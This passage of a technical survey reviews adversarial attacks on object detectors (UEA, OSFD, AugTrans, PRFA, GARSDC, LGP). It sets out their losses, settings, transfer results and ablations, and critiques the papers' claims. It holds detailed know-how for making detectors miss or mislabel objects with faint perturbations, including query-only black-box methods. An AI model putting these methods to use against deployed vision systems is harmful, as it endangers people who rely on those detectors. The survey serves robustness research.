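The first part comes from generative adversarial networks: a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered images from clean ones, and the generator learns to make this difficult. The L2 part penalises the distance between the altered and clean images. Both parts keep the changes small without setting a hard limit. L_DAG is DAG's class loss, applied to proposals that score at least 0.7. Here ε is a weight, not a perturbation budget. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, β to 1, and ε to 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the two layers that the last part uses.

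That last part, the attention-weighted feature loss, brings in the objectness map:

$$L_{Fea} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left\|A_m \circ (X_m - R_m)\right\|_2\right]$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- E_I is the average over training images I.
- M is the number of backbone layers under attack, here two layers of VGG16 called conv3-3 and conv4-2.
- X_m is the feature map that layer m computes from the altered image.
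- R_m is a random feature map of the same size, which stays fixed throughout training.
- A_m is the objectness map, resized to fit layer m.
- The circle means multiplication entry by entry.

Minimising this loss pulls the features towards random values. A mismatch adds more to the loss where A_m is large, so the generator learns to scramble the features of likely objects. Where A_m is zero, the features have no effect on this loss.

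### From proposals to weights

To build the map, Wei and colleagues take the 300 proposals with the highest RPN scores. For each pixel p, they add up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divide by the total number of proposals:

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n:\,p \in t_n} s_n$$

where s_n is the score of proposal t_n. Suppose there are only four proposals, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The first three overlap on a car, and the last lies on a patch of road.

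| Pixel | Scores that count | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the first three | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.6 |
| Covered only by the last | 0.3 | 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 |
| Covered by none | 0 | 0 |

The pixel on the car gets eight times the weight of the pixel on the road. If the sum were divided by the number of proposals covering the pixel, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.3. Dividing by all four makes the weight depend on how many proposals cover the pixel, as well as on their scores.

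This also gives more weight to objects covered by many proposals. If 150 of the 300 proposals cover a bus with an average score of 0.9, its pixels get a weight of 0.45. A distant bird covered by ten proposals with the same average score gets 0.03. Wei and colleagues report results by object category but not by object size, so it is unclear whether UEA misses small objects more often.

The final step resizes the map to each layer's grid, which has a quarter of the image's resolution at conv3-3 and an eighth at conv4-2. Because proposals are rectangles, the background in the corners of a box gets the same weight as the object inside it.

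The resulting map softly weights features but does not mask pixels, so the generator can change any pixel. The other three losses do not use the map. Background pixels can also influence the weighted features, because each conv4-2 feature depends on an area of 76 × 76 pixels. A feature at the edge of a box therefore responds to changes up to about 38 pixels outside the box. Black-box attacks can also use objectness to narrow their search, as PRFA did in 2021.

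Wei and colleagues say the weighting makes the perturbation harder to see because it limits the number of altered pixels. They support this with example images in which UEA's changes are less visible than DAG's, but they give no pixel counts or distortion scores.

### Results, and what the two detectors have in common

Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007, using Faster R-CNN as the white-box model. They tested it on the 4,952 test images against Faster R-CNN and the one-stage SSD300.

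| Measure | Clean images | After DAG | After UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP of Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| mAP of SSD300 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Seconds to attack one image | – | 9.3 | 0.01 |

The two attacks were equally strong on Faster R-CNN, but only UEA did much damage to SSD300. UEA was also about 930 times faster, not counting the time needed to train the generator. In five example images, Faster R-CNN detected nothing after the attack. SSD300 detected nothing in three of them and detected wrong objects in the other two.

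For video, Wei and colleagues trained both detectors on ImageNet VID, a collection of short clips with 30 object classes, and attacked every frame. The attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 0.43 to 0.03 and that of SSD300 from 0.50 to 0.06. The reported time was 0.3 seconds, thirty times that for still photographs. If this is the time per frame, the attack is too slow for live video.

Both detectors use VGG16 as their backbone, which makes the transfer to SSD300 less surprising. Their weights differ because SSD300 was trained on additional data, but the attacked layers have the same design. Wei and colleagues give this shared design as their reason for attacking features. They expect UEA to work on many other detectors, but they did not test one with a different backbone.

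*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found that attacks transferred between ResNet backbones of 50 and 101 layers, and concluded that the backbone plays the more crucial role in transfer. But a shared backbone is not enough for an attack to transfer, since DAG also used the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN and barely affected SSD300. The feature loss therefore seems to have improved transfer, at least between two detectors with the same type of backbone.

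The ablation supports this but does not show whether the objectness map helped. Wei and colleagues compared the full attack with a version that had no feature loss. The two did similar damage to Faster R-CNN, but the full attack was much stronger on SSD300. However, the version without the feature loss lacks both the feature scrambling and the map. Measuring the effect of the map alone would require a third version that scrambles features equally across the whole image. That version would need a constant weight equal to the map's average, because setting every weight to 1 would also make the feature loss much stronger.

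### OSFD: finding objects through the features themselves

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) presents OSFD, another attack on backbone features. OSFD does not need proposal scores to decide which features to suppress. It uses the strength of the features themselves, because a detector's backbone usually responds strongly where there are objects and weakly elsewhere.

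The attacker maximises

$$L_{OSFD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\left(F_{ij}(T(\tilde{x})) - k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2$$

Here x is the clean image, x̃ is the altered one, and F_ij is the j-th of N_i features in stage i of the backbone. T is a random transformation applied to the altered image, and k is 3. No pixel value may change by more than 5 on the 0–255 scale.

Suppose a feature on an object has a value of 10. The loss compares it with 3 × 10 = 30, so the squared difference starts at 400. Lowering the feature to 5 would increase the squared difference to 625, while raising it to 15 would reduce it to 225. The attack tries to increase the difference, so it suppresses the feature. Next to the object, the clean value might be only 1, which makes the reference value 3. If T rotates part of the object into that position, the feature might rise to 4, which is above the reference,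 so the attack raises it further. As a result, the object fades from the feature map and the area around it starts to look like an object.

Without T, the altered image's features start out nearly equal to the clean ones, so the derivative of each squared difference is about 2(1 − k)F, or −4F when k is 3. The derivative for a feature of 10 is ten times as large as for a feature of 1, so the feature values act as a soft map of the objects, much like A_m in UEA. OSFD needs no RPN, so the attacker can also compute it on one-stage detectors such as YOLOv3.

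OSFD does use object boxes in the transformation T. It rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near the centre of an object or of the image, enlarges it by an amount that depends on the size of a randomly chosen object, and blurs it. The scale factor for height is

$$s_h = \min\left(1 + 0.8\,\frac{b_h}{I_h},\; 1.1\right)$$

where b_h is the height of the box and I_h that of the image. An object that takes up 5% of the image's height gives a factor of 1.04. At 12.5%, the factor reaches its limit of 1.1, so all taller objects are treated alike.

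### How well OSFD transfers, and which part helps

Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2012. They computed each perturbation in 200 steps on one of four detectors and tested it on seven others. The table gives the average mAP of those seven, over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. On clean images, the average was between 0.62 and 0.64.

| Perturbation computed on | TOG | NRDM | OSFD loss with DIM | Full OSFD |
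|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.373 | 0.272 | 0.150 | 0.118 |
| VFNet | 0.215 | 0.138 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.130 | 0.147 | 0.058 | 0.039 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.085 | 0.054 |

NRDM is an older attack that pushes features away from their clean values, and Ding and colleagues treat it as the case k = 1. The DIM transformation randomly resizes and pads the image without using object boxes. TOG and NRDM also used DIM in these tests.

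The backbone also affected these results. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone reduced the mAP of the four detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, including DETR, to between 0.001 and 0.004. YOLOX, which has a different convolutional backbone, kept an mAP of 0.144. Ding and colleagues did not run UEA because they considered TOG the stronger attack. These results therefore don't compare the proposal map with OSFD's approach.

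The change from NRDM to the OSFD loss with DIM shows the effect of raising k from 1 to 3. The average mAP fell for every source detector, and three of the four lost between 45% and 63% of the remaining mAP. Suppressing strong features clearly helps transfer, but k also changes the direction in which the features move, so some of the gain may not come from concentrating on objects.

No experiment isolates the effect of using object boxes, because each test removes a whole operation instead of replacing it with one that ignores the boxes. On Faster R-CNN, removing the rotation raised the average mAP from 0.039 to 0.062, removing the resizing raised it to 0.048, and removing the blur raised it to 0.046. Removing all three raised it to 0.195.

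The closest comparison gives little evidence that box-aware resizing helps. OSFD without rotation, which still resizes by object size and blurs the image, scored 0.062, while DIM, which ignores object size, scored 0.058. The two also differ in other settings, so the boxes may still help, but most of the full method's advantage over DIM seems to depend on rotation.

### Later tests of OSFD and of object-aware transformations

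OSFD did well in an independent comparison by Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*. Perturbations computed on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of six detectors, including YOLOv3 itself, by 84% to 93%. They reduced the mAP of DINO, a newer detection transformer with a large Swin transformer backbone, by only 27%. Perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN reduced DINO's mAP by 15%, and those computed on a Mask R-CNN with a smaller Swin backbone reduced it by 40%, so the most effective source was again the one with the most similar backbone.

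Winter and colleagues also separated errors in finding objects from errors in naming them. When they transferred OSFD from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN, average precision with all classes merged into one fell by 95%, but the share of real objects that the detector found and labelled correctly fell by only 66%. This suggests that false boxes scored higher than many of the remaining correct detections, which fits the extra boxes Ding and colleagues saw around attacked objects.

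OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with UEA's 0.01 seconds on different hardware. Its changes were also relatively visible despite its low pixel limit. It had the lowest L-infinity norm in the comparison, at 7 levels, but scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on neural network features. EBAD scored 0.11 with a limit of 10 levels. Both scores are below 0.2, the range in which Winter and colleagues found changes hard to see.

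Findings on detection transformers conflict. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports, based on baseline figures from an earlier paper, that attacks computed on other models leave DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone largely intact. But OSFD reduced the score of the same type of DETR from 0.623 to 0.004 in tests by Ding and colleagues, and by about 90% in tests by Winter and colleagues. DINO with a Swin backbone may therefore resist attacks more because of its backbone than because of its object queries, although the two models also differ in size and training.

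In *AugTrans*, Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026) developed the idea of object-aware transformations further. Their attack also rotates images around objects and scales them by object size, but it maximises the detector's own losses, with double weight on the RPN's objectness loss. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered YOLOv5s's score on COCO from 32.6 to 2.06 and DETR's from 42.5 to 2.8, and left DINO at 5.4. Both transformers also used ResNet-50 backbones, although Pandey and colleagues present the results as transfer between fundamentally different architectures.

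An attacker does not need human-made labels for these transformations. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the true boxes with those that Faster R-CNN predicted on the clean image, mAP after the attack was 1.93 instead of 2.06 on YOLOv5s, 2.42 instead of 2.8 on DETR, and 6.26 instead of 5.4 on DINO. They ran each experiment with one random seed, so small differences may be noise. They also report that box-aware resizing contributed more than any other part of the transformation, whereas rotation contributed most in OSFD.

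## Searching only where objects are likely (PRFA, 2021)

UEA, OSFD and AugTrans compute gradients on a model that the attacker controls. An attacker without such a model can only submit altered images and look at the boxes and scores the detector returns, which don't show what pixels to change next. A 640 × 480 colour image has 921,600 pixel values, so estimating the gradient one value at a time would take that many queries.

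Black-box attackers therefore try to shrink the search. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018), on image classifiers, roughly halved the number of queries by searching a smaller space with the same optimiser. The background is the obvious part to leave out when attacking a detector. If objects cover a fifth of the image, about four in five small random changes miss them. Skipping those would cut queries by up to 80% if the background had no effect on the scores. The real reduction should be smaller because receptive fields extend beyond the objects.

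Liang, Wu and colleagues (2022) apply this idea in *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (PRFA), which appeared at ICCV in 2021. They describe PRFA as the first query-based black-box attack on object detectors.

### What the attacker tries to lower

The attacker sees the boxes that remain after NMS, each with its best class and score. Suppressing one box is often not enough to hide the object. Suppose NMS has deleted a box that scored 0.85 because it overlapped one that scored 0.9. If the attack lowers the higher score to 0.3, NMS no longer deletes the other box, and the detector still finds the object.

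PRFA counts an image as successfully attacked only when every remaining box either has the wrong label or overlaps the real objects with an IoU below 0.5. To get there, the attacker minimises

$$H = \sum_{y}\sum_{n}\sum_{m}\Big[\mathrm{IoU}(b_n, g_m)\cdot \mathbb{1}_{f_n \ge \zeta} + \lambda\,\big(f_n - \max_{C \ne y} f_C\big)\cdot \mathbb{1}_{f_n < \zeta}\Big]$$

For each class y, n runs over the predicted boxes b_n of that class and m over the real boxes g_m. Box b_n has score f_n, the threshold ζ is 0.9, and λ balances the two terms. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

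A box with a score of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the sum, and the attacker reduces this by pushing the box off the object. A box with a score of 0.6 whose runner-up class scores 0.3 adds 0.3λ, and the attacker reduces this by narrowing the gap between the two scores. Computing the second term requires the runner-up's score, although Liang and colleagues describe the attack as using only the top score of each box. The objective does not reward false boxes on the background.

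### Random squares, flipped signs and parallel search

PRFA builds on *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which attacks classifiers using random search. At each query, the attacker picks a square at a random position and, in each colour channel, moves all its pixel values to either the upper or the lower limit of the budget. The attacker keeps the change if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search goes on, much as a gradient method reduces its step size.

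In PRFA, the first squares cover 5% of the image, which makes them 124 pixels wide in a 640 × 480 image. Their area halves at 20, 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 queries, and after the last halving they are 22 pixels wide. The perturbation budget is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 brightness levels out of 255.

Liang and colleagues made two changes to the search itself. The first reverses the sign of the noise in half of each square, giving two adjoining rectangles with opposite signs. They had noticed that a detector is more likely to split an object into several boxes when different parts of the object carry different noise.

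The other change is to alter several squares in one query. The paper's analysis gives a convergence rate of 1/√(QP) for Q queries with P squares each, compared with 1/√Q for one square at a time. However, the published schedule starts P at 4 and halves it at queries 20 and 100, so the attack alters more than one square per query only for the first 100 of up to 4,000 queries.

### Three ways to estimate where the objects are

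PRFA also limits the random positions to an area of high objectness. Liang and colleagues propose three ways to find it:

- **Segmentation masks from Mask R-CNN**, a detector that also outlines the pixels of each object. They suggest these for attacks on detectors with anchors.
- **Key points from RepPoints**, a detector that represents each object as a set of points. They suggest these for attacks on detectors without anchors.
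- **The attacked detector's own output boxes.**

Masks and key points require a second model, and they help only if that model finds the same objects as the one under attack. The attacker gets the output boxes from a single query on the clean image, and these boxes mark exactly the detections the attack has to remove. They are less precise than a mask and lack the graded weights of UEA's proposal-score map, but an attacker who sees only the final boxes cannot compute that map.

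All the reported experiments use the attacked detector's own output, so it is unknown whether a mask that follows an object's outline would save more queries than a rectangle.

Liang and colleagues' reason for expecting any of these regions to help is also weaker than it looks. They observed that perturbations from DAG and UEA gather around objects' contours and critical points, but DAG's loss uses only proposals that overlap real objects, and UEA gives extra weight to features inside proposals. Both attacks would favour objects even if background pixels were equally useful.

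### How much the region contributed

The tests used the first 100 images of COCO's validation set and allowed 4,000 queries per image. The ablation on Faster R-CNN started with a plain search using random squares and added the parts of the attack to it. Medium objects have an area between 32² and 96² pixels, and large objects have an area above 96² pixels.

| Version | mAP | mAP, medium objects | mAP, large objects | Average queries |
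|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.74 | – |
| Squares anywhere | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 3,787 |
| Squares in the objectness region | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3,667 |
| Region and flip | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 3,342 |
| Region and parallel search | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 3,513 |
| Full PRFA | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 3,331 |

Random squares over the whole image account for 0.24 of the total drop of 0.31. Limiting the search to the region where objects are likely adds 0.02, which could easily be chance on 100 images. The flip and the parallel search together add 0.05. Limiting the region helps almost entirely on medium objects, perhaps because random squares hit large ones often enough.

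The region also saved 120 queries, or 26% of the 456 that the full attack saved over the plain search. Liang and colleagues credit the flip with 97% of the query savings, but they count savings from the version that already has the region. Counted from the plain search, the flip's share is 71%. They did not test the flip or the parallel search without the region, so the region's value may be different when those are already in use.

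The averages probably understate all these reductions in queries. An older attack in the same comparison barely affected the detectors, and it averaged exactly 4,000 queries on three of the four detectors. Failed attacks therefore seem to be counted as using the full limit of 4,000 queries, which pulls every average towards that number. If successful attacks took 2,000 queries on average, for example, the averages in the table would mean that the plain search succeeded on 11% of the images, the search with the region on 17%, and the full attack on 33%.

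### Unrestricted search on other detectors

PRFA had its largest advantage on Faster R-CNN. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same first author, provides four further comparisons. The table gives mAP after each attack, with average queries in brackets.

| Detector | Clean | Square Attack | PRFA |
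|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.28 (3,786) | 0.21 (3,331) |
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.23 (3,505) | 0.20 (3,500) |
| YOLOv3 | 0.45 | 0.25 (3,192) | 0.24 (2,949) |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.21 (3,578) | 0.23 (3,395) |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.33 (3,751) | 0.31 (3,570) |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 (3,591) | 0.25 (3,697) |
| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.32 (3,502) | 0.31 (3,220) |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.45 (3,957) | 0.41 (3,925) |

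On average, PRFA's mAP is only 0.02 lower than that of the unrestricted Square Attack, and that difference reflects the flip and the parallel search as well as the region. On FCOS, a detector without anchors, Square Attack does slightly better overall, but the two are practically tied at an IoU of 0.5, the threshold PRFA targets, with 0.35 for Square Attack and 0.34 for PRFA.

Liang and colleagues observe in the PRFA paper that Square Attack's perturbations gather around objects as the number of queries grows, even when the search is unrestricted. This helps explain why the region matters so little. They do not measure this drift, but it follows from the way the search works. A square far from every object rarely lowers the loss, so the attacker usually undoes it, while useful squares near objects accumulate. The accepted changes thus show which pixels are sensitive, but finding them uses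 queries.

An objectness estimate supplies a rough version of that map at the start. It should help most when queries are scarce or objects cover little of the image, and less after thousands of queries. It could make the attack less effective if it excludes useful background pixels. This may have happened on FCOS, but no experiment tested this explanation.

The follow-up attack, GARSDC, searches the whole image instead of an estimated region, because the estimate can be wrong. It is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates two perturbations, and it rewards false boxes as well as missed objects. On ATSS, FCOS, GFL, CenterNet, YOLOX and DetectoRS, it lowered mAP by an average of 0.12 more than PRFA did, with about 1,000 fewer queries.

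GARSDC still uses the predicted boxes, so this does not show that knowing where the objects are is useless. It weights each randomly placed window by its overlap with the boxes and discards windows unconnected to any box. Much of its gain also comes from starting with perturbations computed on other detectors. Starting PRFA from such a perturbation improved its result on GFL from 0.31 to 0.21, but its result on YOLOX stayed at 0.31. The improvement on GFL was about five times what using the region had achieved on Faster R-CNN.

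PRFA's perturbations also transferred fairly well between detectors. Those found by querying Faster R-CNN lowered ATSS to 0.30, while the best of three gradient-based attacks on the same detector lowered it to 0.39. Perturbations found on FCOS lowered YOLOv3 to 0.16, below the 0.24 that PRFA reached by querying YOLOv3 directly, so 4,000 queries had not been enough to find the best perturbation. Liang and colleagues did not test how well Square Attack's perturbations transfer, so these results do not show whether restricting the search region helps.

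### Later tests of the same restriction

Some later researchers adopted the restriction without testing it. McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models*, built on EvoAttack, a genetic attack that adds noise where the detector finds objects. They compared their version with EvoAttack on ten images, using DETR and Faster R-CNN, but did not compare either attack with a search over the whole image.

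*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with PatchBandit, although this attack places a patch instead of faint noise. PatchBandit learns which cells of a grid are promising, based on how close each cell is to an object, how much texture it has, and whether it touches the image border. One variant uses none of this information. An attack succeeds if it lowers the score of the image's top class by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less.

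| Detector | Success with context | Success without | Median queries with context | Median queries without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 1,079 | 1,013 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 89.6% | 177 | 353 |
| YOLOS (a transformer) | 59.1% | 61.3% | 290 | 283 |

Context halved the queries on Faster R-CNN and saved none on the other two. The variant also uses a different rule for choosing cells, so even the saving on Faster R-CNN may not come from the context alone. Moreover, the context relies on the true object boxes, which a real attacker would have to estimate. (The paper's text gives a median of 49 calls on YOLOv5. That figure seems to count steps, since 49 steps of 22 queries plus one initial query make 1,079.)

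Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, ran PRFA and two other query-based attacks on newer detectors, with and without restricting the changes to a region. The region is a small set of pixels that alone is enough to produce the detection, and it often extends outside the object's box. The table shows how often each attack removed the only detection in an image. Sparse-RS can change at most 0.5% of the pixels, but by any amount.

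| Attack | YOLO11, whole image | YOLO11, restricted | RT-DETR, whole image | RT-DETR, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% | 24.0% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| PRFA | 17.7% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% | 64.1% | 18.0% | 17.1% |

The restriction reduced success in every case, but it also made the perturbation smaller. On YOLO11, Square Attack altered 7.2% of the image with the restriction, compared with 98.7% without it.

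The restricted attacks also mostly needed fewer queries. On YOLO11, for example, Sparse-RS's average fell from 432 to 268. But these averages must leave out failed attacks. Square Attack failed 72% of the time with a limit of 3,500 steps, so including its failures would put its average above 2,500 instead of at 274. A restricted attack that succeeds only on the easier images will therefore look faster for that reason alone.

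Finding the region also takes about 2,125 extra queries per image, although the attacker can reuse the region for other attacks on the same image. Including those queries, a single restricted Sparse-RS attack needs about 2,400, more than five times as many as an unrestricted one. PRFA's output boxes take only one query to obtain, but Navaratnarajah and colleagues did not test restricting attacks to them.

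## Holding the perturbation to the objects to make it less visible (LGP, 2023)

Restricting Square Attack to a small region made it less successful but left more than nine tenths of the image untouched. An attacker might accept that trade if it makes the perturbation harder to notice. In *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed a white-box attack with this aim, called LGP ("local perturbations with adaptively global attacks"), which tries to make objects vanish. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who published background patches in 2018.)

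### The case against one limit for the whole image

Most attacks on detectors use one L-infinity limit, such as 8 brightness levels, for the whole image. Li and colleagues object that this limits the size of the largest change but does not control where it falls. In their example images, DAG leaves visible noise on smooth backgrounds and heavily changes a small car. They also consider computation on empty areas wasteful.

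However, an L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so noise on the sky does not reduce the change allowed on a car. In sign-gradient attacks such as TOG, the noise spreads because a background pixel that barely affects the detector changes as much as a pixel on an object. A penalty on total distortion discourages this spread, because changing a pixel is then worthwhile only if it lowers the attack loss by more than it raises the penalty.

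### How LGP works

The attacker runs the detector on the clean image and collects its boxes before NMS. For each object, the attacker selects the five boxes with the highest IoU and five more with high class scores. On Faster R-CNN, this gives 34 target boxes per image, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. Selecting boxes per object keeps large objects covered by many proposals from dominating the attack, as they can in UEA's map.

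The detector's boxes shift as the image changes, so at every iteration the attacker matches each original target with the current box that fits it best in overlap and score. DAG dealt with the same problem by attacking about 3,000 proposals at once.

The attack loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(L_{shape}+L_{loc}\right)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}L_{cls}$$

$$L_{shape} = d(w_n,\zeta w_n)+d(h_n,\zeta h_n), \qquad L_{loc} = \mathrm{IoU}(b_n,g_n)-d(o_n,o_n^{g}), \qquad L_{cls} = -z_n$$

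Here b_n is a target box with width w_n, height h_n and centre o_n, g_n is the real object's box with centre o_n^g, and z_n is the target's score for "background". The function d is the smooth L1 distance, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. Minimising the loss distorts the box's size, moves it off the object and raises its background score. For detectors without a background score, Li and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss instead.

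The attack shrinks boxes on COCO, where the factor ζ is 0.1, and enlarges them on DOTA, a set of aerial photographs with rotated boxes, where ζ is 3. A box shrunk to a tenth of its width and height around the same centre has an IoU of 0.01 with the original, and a box three times as wide and high has an IoU of 0.11. Either would count as a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5, even with the right label. Li and colleagues used a different ζ for each dataset, although they say that LGP needs no new settings for a new dataset.

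The attacker then minimises the attack loss and the distortion together:

$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_{\gamma}\left\{\lambda_1\mathcal{L}+\lambda_2\mathcal{D}(x,x+\gamma)\right\}$$

where γ is the perturbation, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. No fixed limit applies to any pixel. The distortion term D depends on a heatmap H, which gives each pixel (u, v) a price:

$$H(u,v)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\dfrac{(u-u_c)^2+(v-v_c)^2}{w^2+h^2}} & \text{inside an object's enlarged box}\\[2mm] 1 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

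The point (u_c, v_c) is the centre of the object's box, and the enlarged box is 1.5 times as wide and high. The price is 0 at the centre, 0.5 at the corners of the original box and 0.75 at the corners of the enlarged one, and then it jumps to 1. (Li and colleagues also multiply the whole map by a constant η without giving its value.) In UEA, a high map value attracts the attack, whereas in LGP it makes a change more expensive. The distortion term is

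$$\mathcal{D}=d\left(x^{bg},(x+\gamma)^{bg}\right)+d\left(H x^{fg},H(x+\gamma)^{fg}\right)+\epsilon\,\|H\gamma\|_2$$

where bg marks the background, fg marks the objects that the detector still finds, and ε is 0.1. The first part charges background changes in full, and the second charges changes on objects at the lower price. The third adds the L2 norm of the weighted perturbation.

After each iteration, the attacker checks which objects the detector still finds. Once the detector classifies all of an object's target boxes as background, the attacker removes the penalty that pushes the noise in that object's region back towards zero. The attack stops when the detector finds no more objects or after 50 iterations. The boxes determine the shape of the heatmap, whereas some later attacks learn where to perturb.

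### A price instead of a mask

Unlike a hard mask, LGP's heatmap lets the attacker change a background pixel if this lowers the attack loss enough. Li and colleagues tested the difference on Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector for aerial images with a clean mAP of 83.3. Masking out the background raised the mAP after a PGD attack from 10.0 to 54.4, and the mAP after LGP from 4.0 to 19.0. PGD thus kept 39% of its reduction in mAP, while LGP kept 81%.

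Much of PGD's strength therefore came from pixels outside the objects, although the attack was meant to disrupt the objects' bounding boxes. The test may exaggerate the background's contribution. Li and colleagues write that a mask could "destroy learned perturbations", which suggests that they removed the background from finished perturbations. An attack that used the mask from the start could adapt to it and might lose less strength.

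### Results on sixteen detectors

Li and colleagues attacked eight detectors on COCO and eight on DOTA. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for versions with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| COCO detector | Clean | After LGP | DOTA detector | Clean | After LGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51.0 | 1.5 | Oriented R-CNN | 83.3 | 4.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 51.3 | 0.8 | Gliding Vertex | 81.3 | 23.1 |
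| SABL Faster R-CNN | 50.7 | 3.1 | RoI Transformer | 86.5 | 20.8 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 47.6 | 10.4 | ReDet | 83.3 | 22.0 |
| RepPoints | 49.0 | 5.0 | Rotated RetinaNet | 74.7 | 10.2 |
| TOOD | 51.8 | 5.9 | Rotated FCOS | 78.7 | 4.9 |
| VFNet | 51.3 | 11.2 | S²A-Net | 81.2 | 5.2 |
| Deformable DETR | 60.7 | 12.3 | AO2-DETR | 85.0 | 8.6 |

The average reduction was 88% on COCO and 85% on DOTA. Selecting 50 boxes per object by IoU instead of 5 lowered RoI Transformer's mAP further, from 20.8 to 9.0. LGP is slow on one-stage detectors because it must sort through thousands of candidates at each iteration. It took 21 seconds per image on RepPoints, compared with 3 for TOG.

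The fall in mAP overstates how many objects the attack hid. Li and colleagues also counted the predicted boxes that overlap a real object with an IoU of at least 0.75. The count fell from 23,053 to 2,496 on Faster R-CNN, but only from 70,048 to 24,513 on Deformable DETR, where about a third of the boxes remained. In *NumbOD*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) re-ran LGP as a baseline for their own attack and found that the boxes in their example images stayed on the main objects. In such cases, an attack meant to hide objects may only mislabel them.

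Li and colleagues also computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN and tested them on four other detectors. They set the distortion of every transferred attack to about the same level, and DAG was slightly better than LGP on three of the four.

| Detector tested | Clean | TOG | DAG | LGP | LGP, three backbones combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 54.0 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| FCOS | 54.0 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
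| GFL | 59.0 | 42.7 | 32.7 | 34.2 | 15.6 |
| DetectoRS | 61.0 | 41.4 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 17.5 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues added up perturbations from Faster R-CNN models with three different backbones, which again suggests that the backbone matters for transfer. They also observe that less visible perturbations tended to transfer worse, so hiding the noise may weaken an attack on other detectors.

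### Whether the perturbation is less visible

Li and colleagues measured distortion in three ways. PSNR-B is a version of PSNR that also penalises block-shaped artefacts, and higher values are better. FID compares the statistics of neural network features between the clean and the altered images. IW-SSIM measures structural similarity, with more weight on areas that carry more information, and they report it as a distance. For FID and IW-SSIM, lower values mean less distortion. These are their results on Faster R-CNN:

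| Attack | mAP | PSNR-B | FID | IW-SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on box positions, limit 8 | 2.4 | 34.4 | 5.12 | 1.54 |
| DAG, limit 8 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 4.56 | 0.95 |
| TOG (vanishing), limit 16 | 3.3 | 39.2 | 1.70 | 0.40 |
| LGP, 10 iterations | 2.3 | 36.5 | 5.02 | 1.75 |
| LGP, 50 iterations | 1.5 | 40.7 | 1.96 | 0.52 |
| LGP, 150 iterations | 1.5 | 43.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

With the standard 50 iterations, LGP beats TOG on PSNR-B but not on FID or IW-SSIM. With 150 iterations, it beats TOG on all three. On RepPoints, however, TOG is still better on FID and IW-SSIM even when LGP runs for 150 iterations. The attacks in these comparisons also differ in strength. TOG reduced RepPoints' mAP to 10.6, whereas LGP reduced it to 5.0 after 50 iterations and 3.0 after 150, so some of LGP's extra distortion may be due to its stronger attack.

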